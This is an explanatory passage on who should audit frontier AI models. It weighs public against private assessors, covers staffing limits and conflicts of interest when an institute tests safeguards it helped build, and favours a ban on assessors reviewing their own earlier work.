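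Government assessors address a different problem, the developer's power to select and pay its own assessors. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared auditing in nine settings, including aviation and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves where the risks were severe and uncertain, checks were expensive and the information was sensitive. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests of critical risks that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public supervision could review a developer's governance and most of its security, and run standard question-and-answer tests. The study did not measure which division of work between public and private bodies produces the best audits.

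Staffing would be difficult. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country with an AI industry the size of America's in 2024 would need hundreds of public employees for this work, with up to a dozen assessing a single threat. The UK's institute had more than 100 technical staff by early 2026, but few governments can match the salaries that developers pay. A government may also want a favourable result, for instance if it sees a domestic developer as an asset in its rivalry with another country.

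Public ownership does not prevent self-review either. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that work by the American and British government institutes led to concrete improvements in OpenAI's systems. An institute that helps improve a safeguard and later tests it has the same reasons as a private assessor to overlook a flaw, except for the fee. The remedy would also be the same, a new test by people who did not help improve the safeguard.

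Of the four options, a ban for the most capable models seems the best starting point, provided it only stops assessors from reviewing their own earlier work and still lets them report flaws and recommend repairs. It would remove the worst conflicts of interest without excluding everyone who has advised a developer. Government assessors could run the tests that are too sensitive for private firms, but we would still need new ways of paying private assessors.
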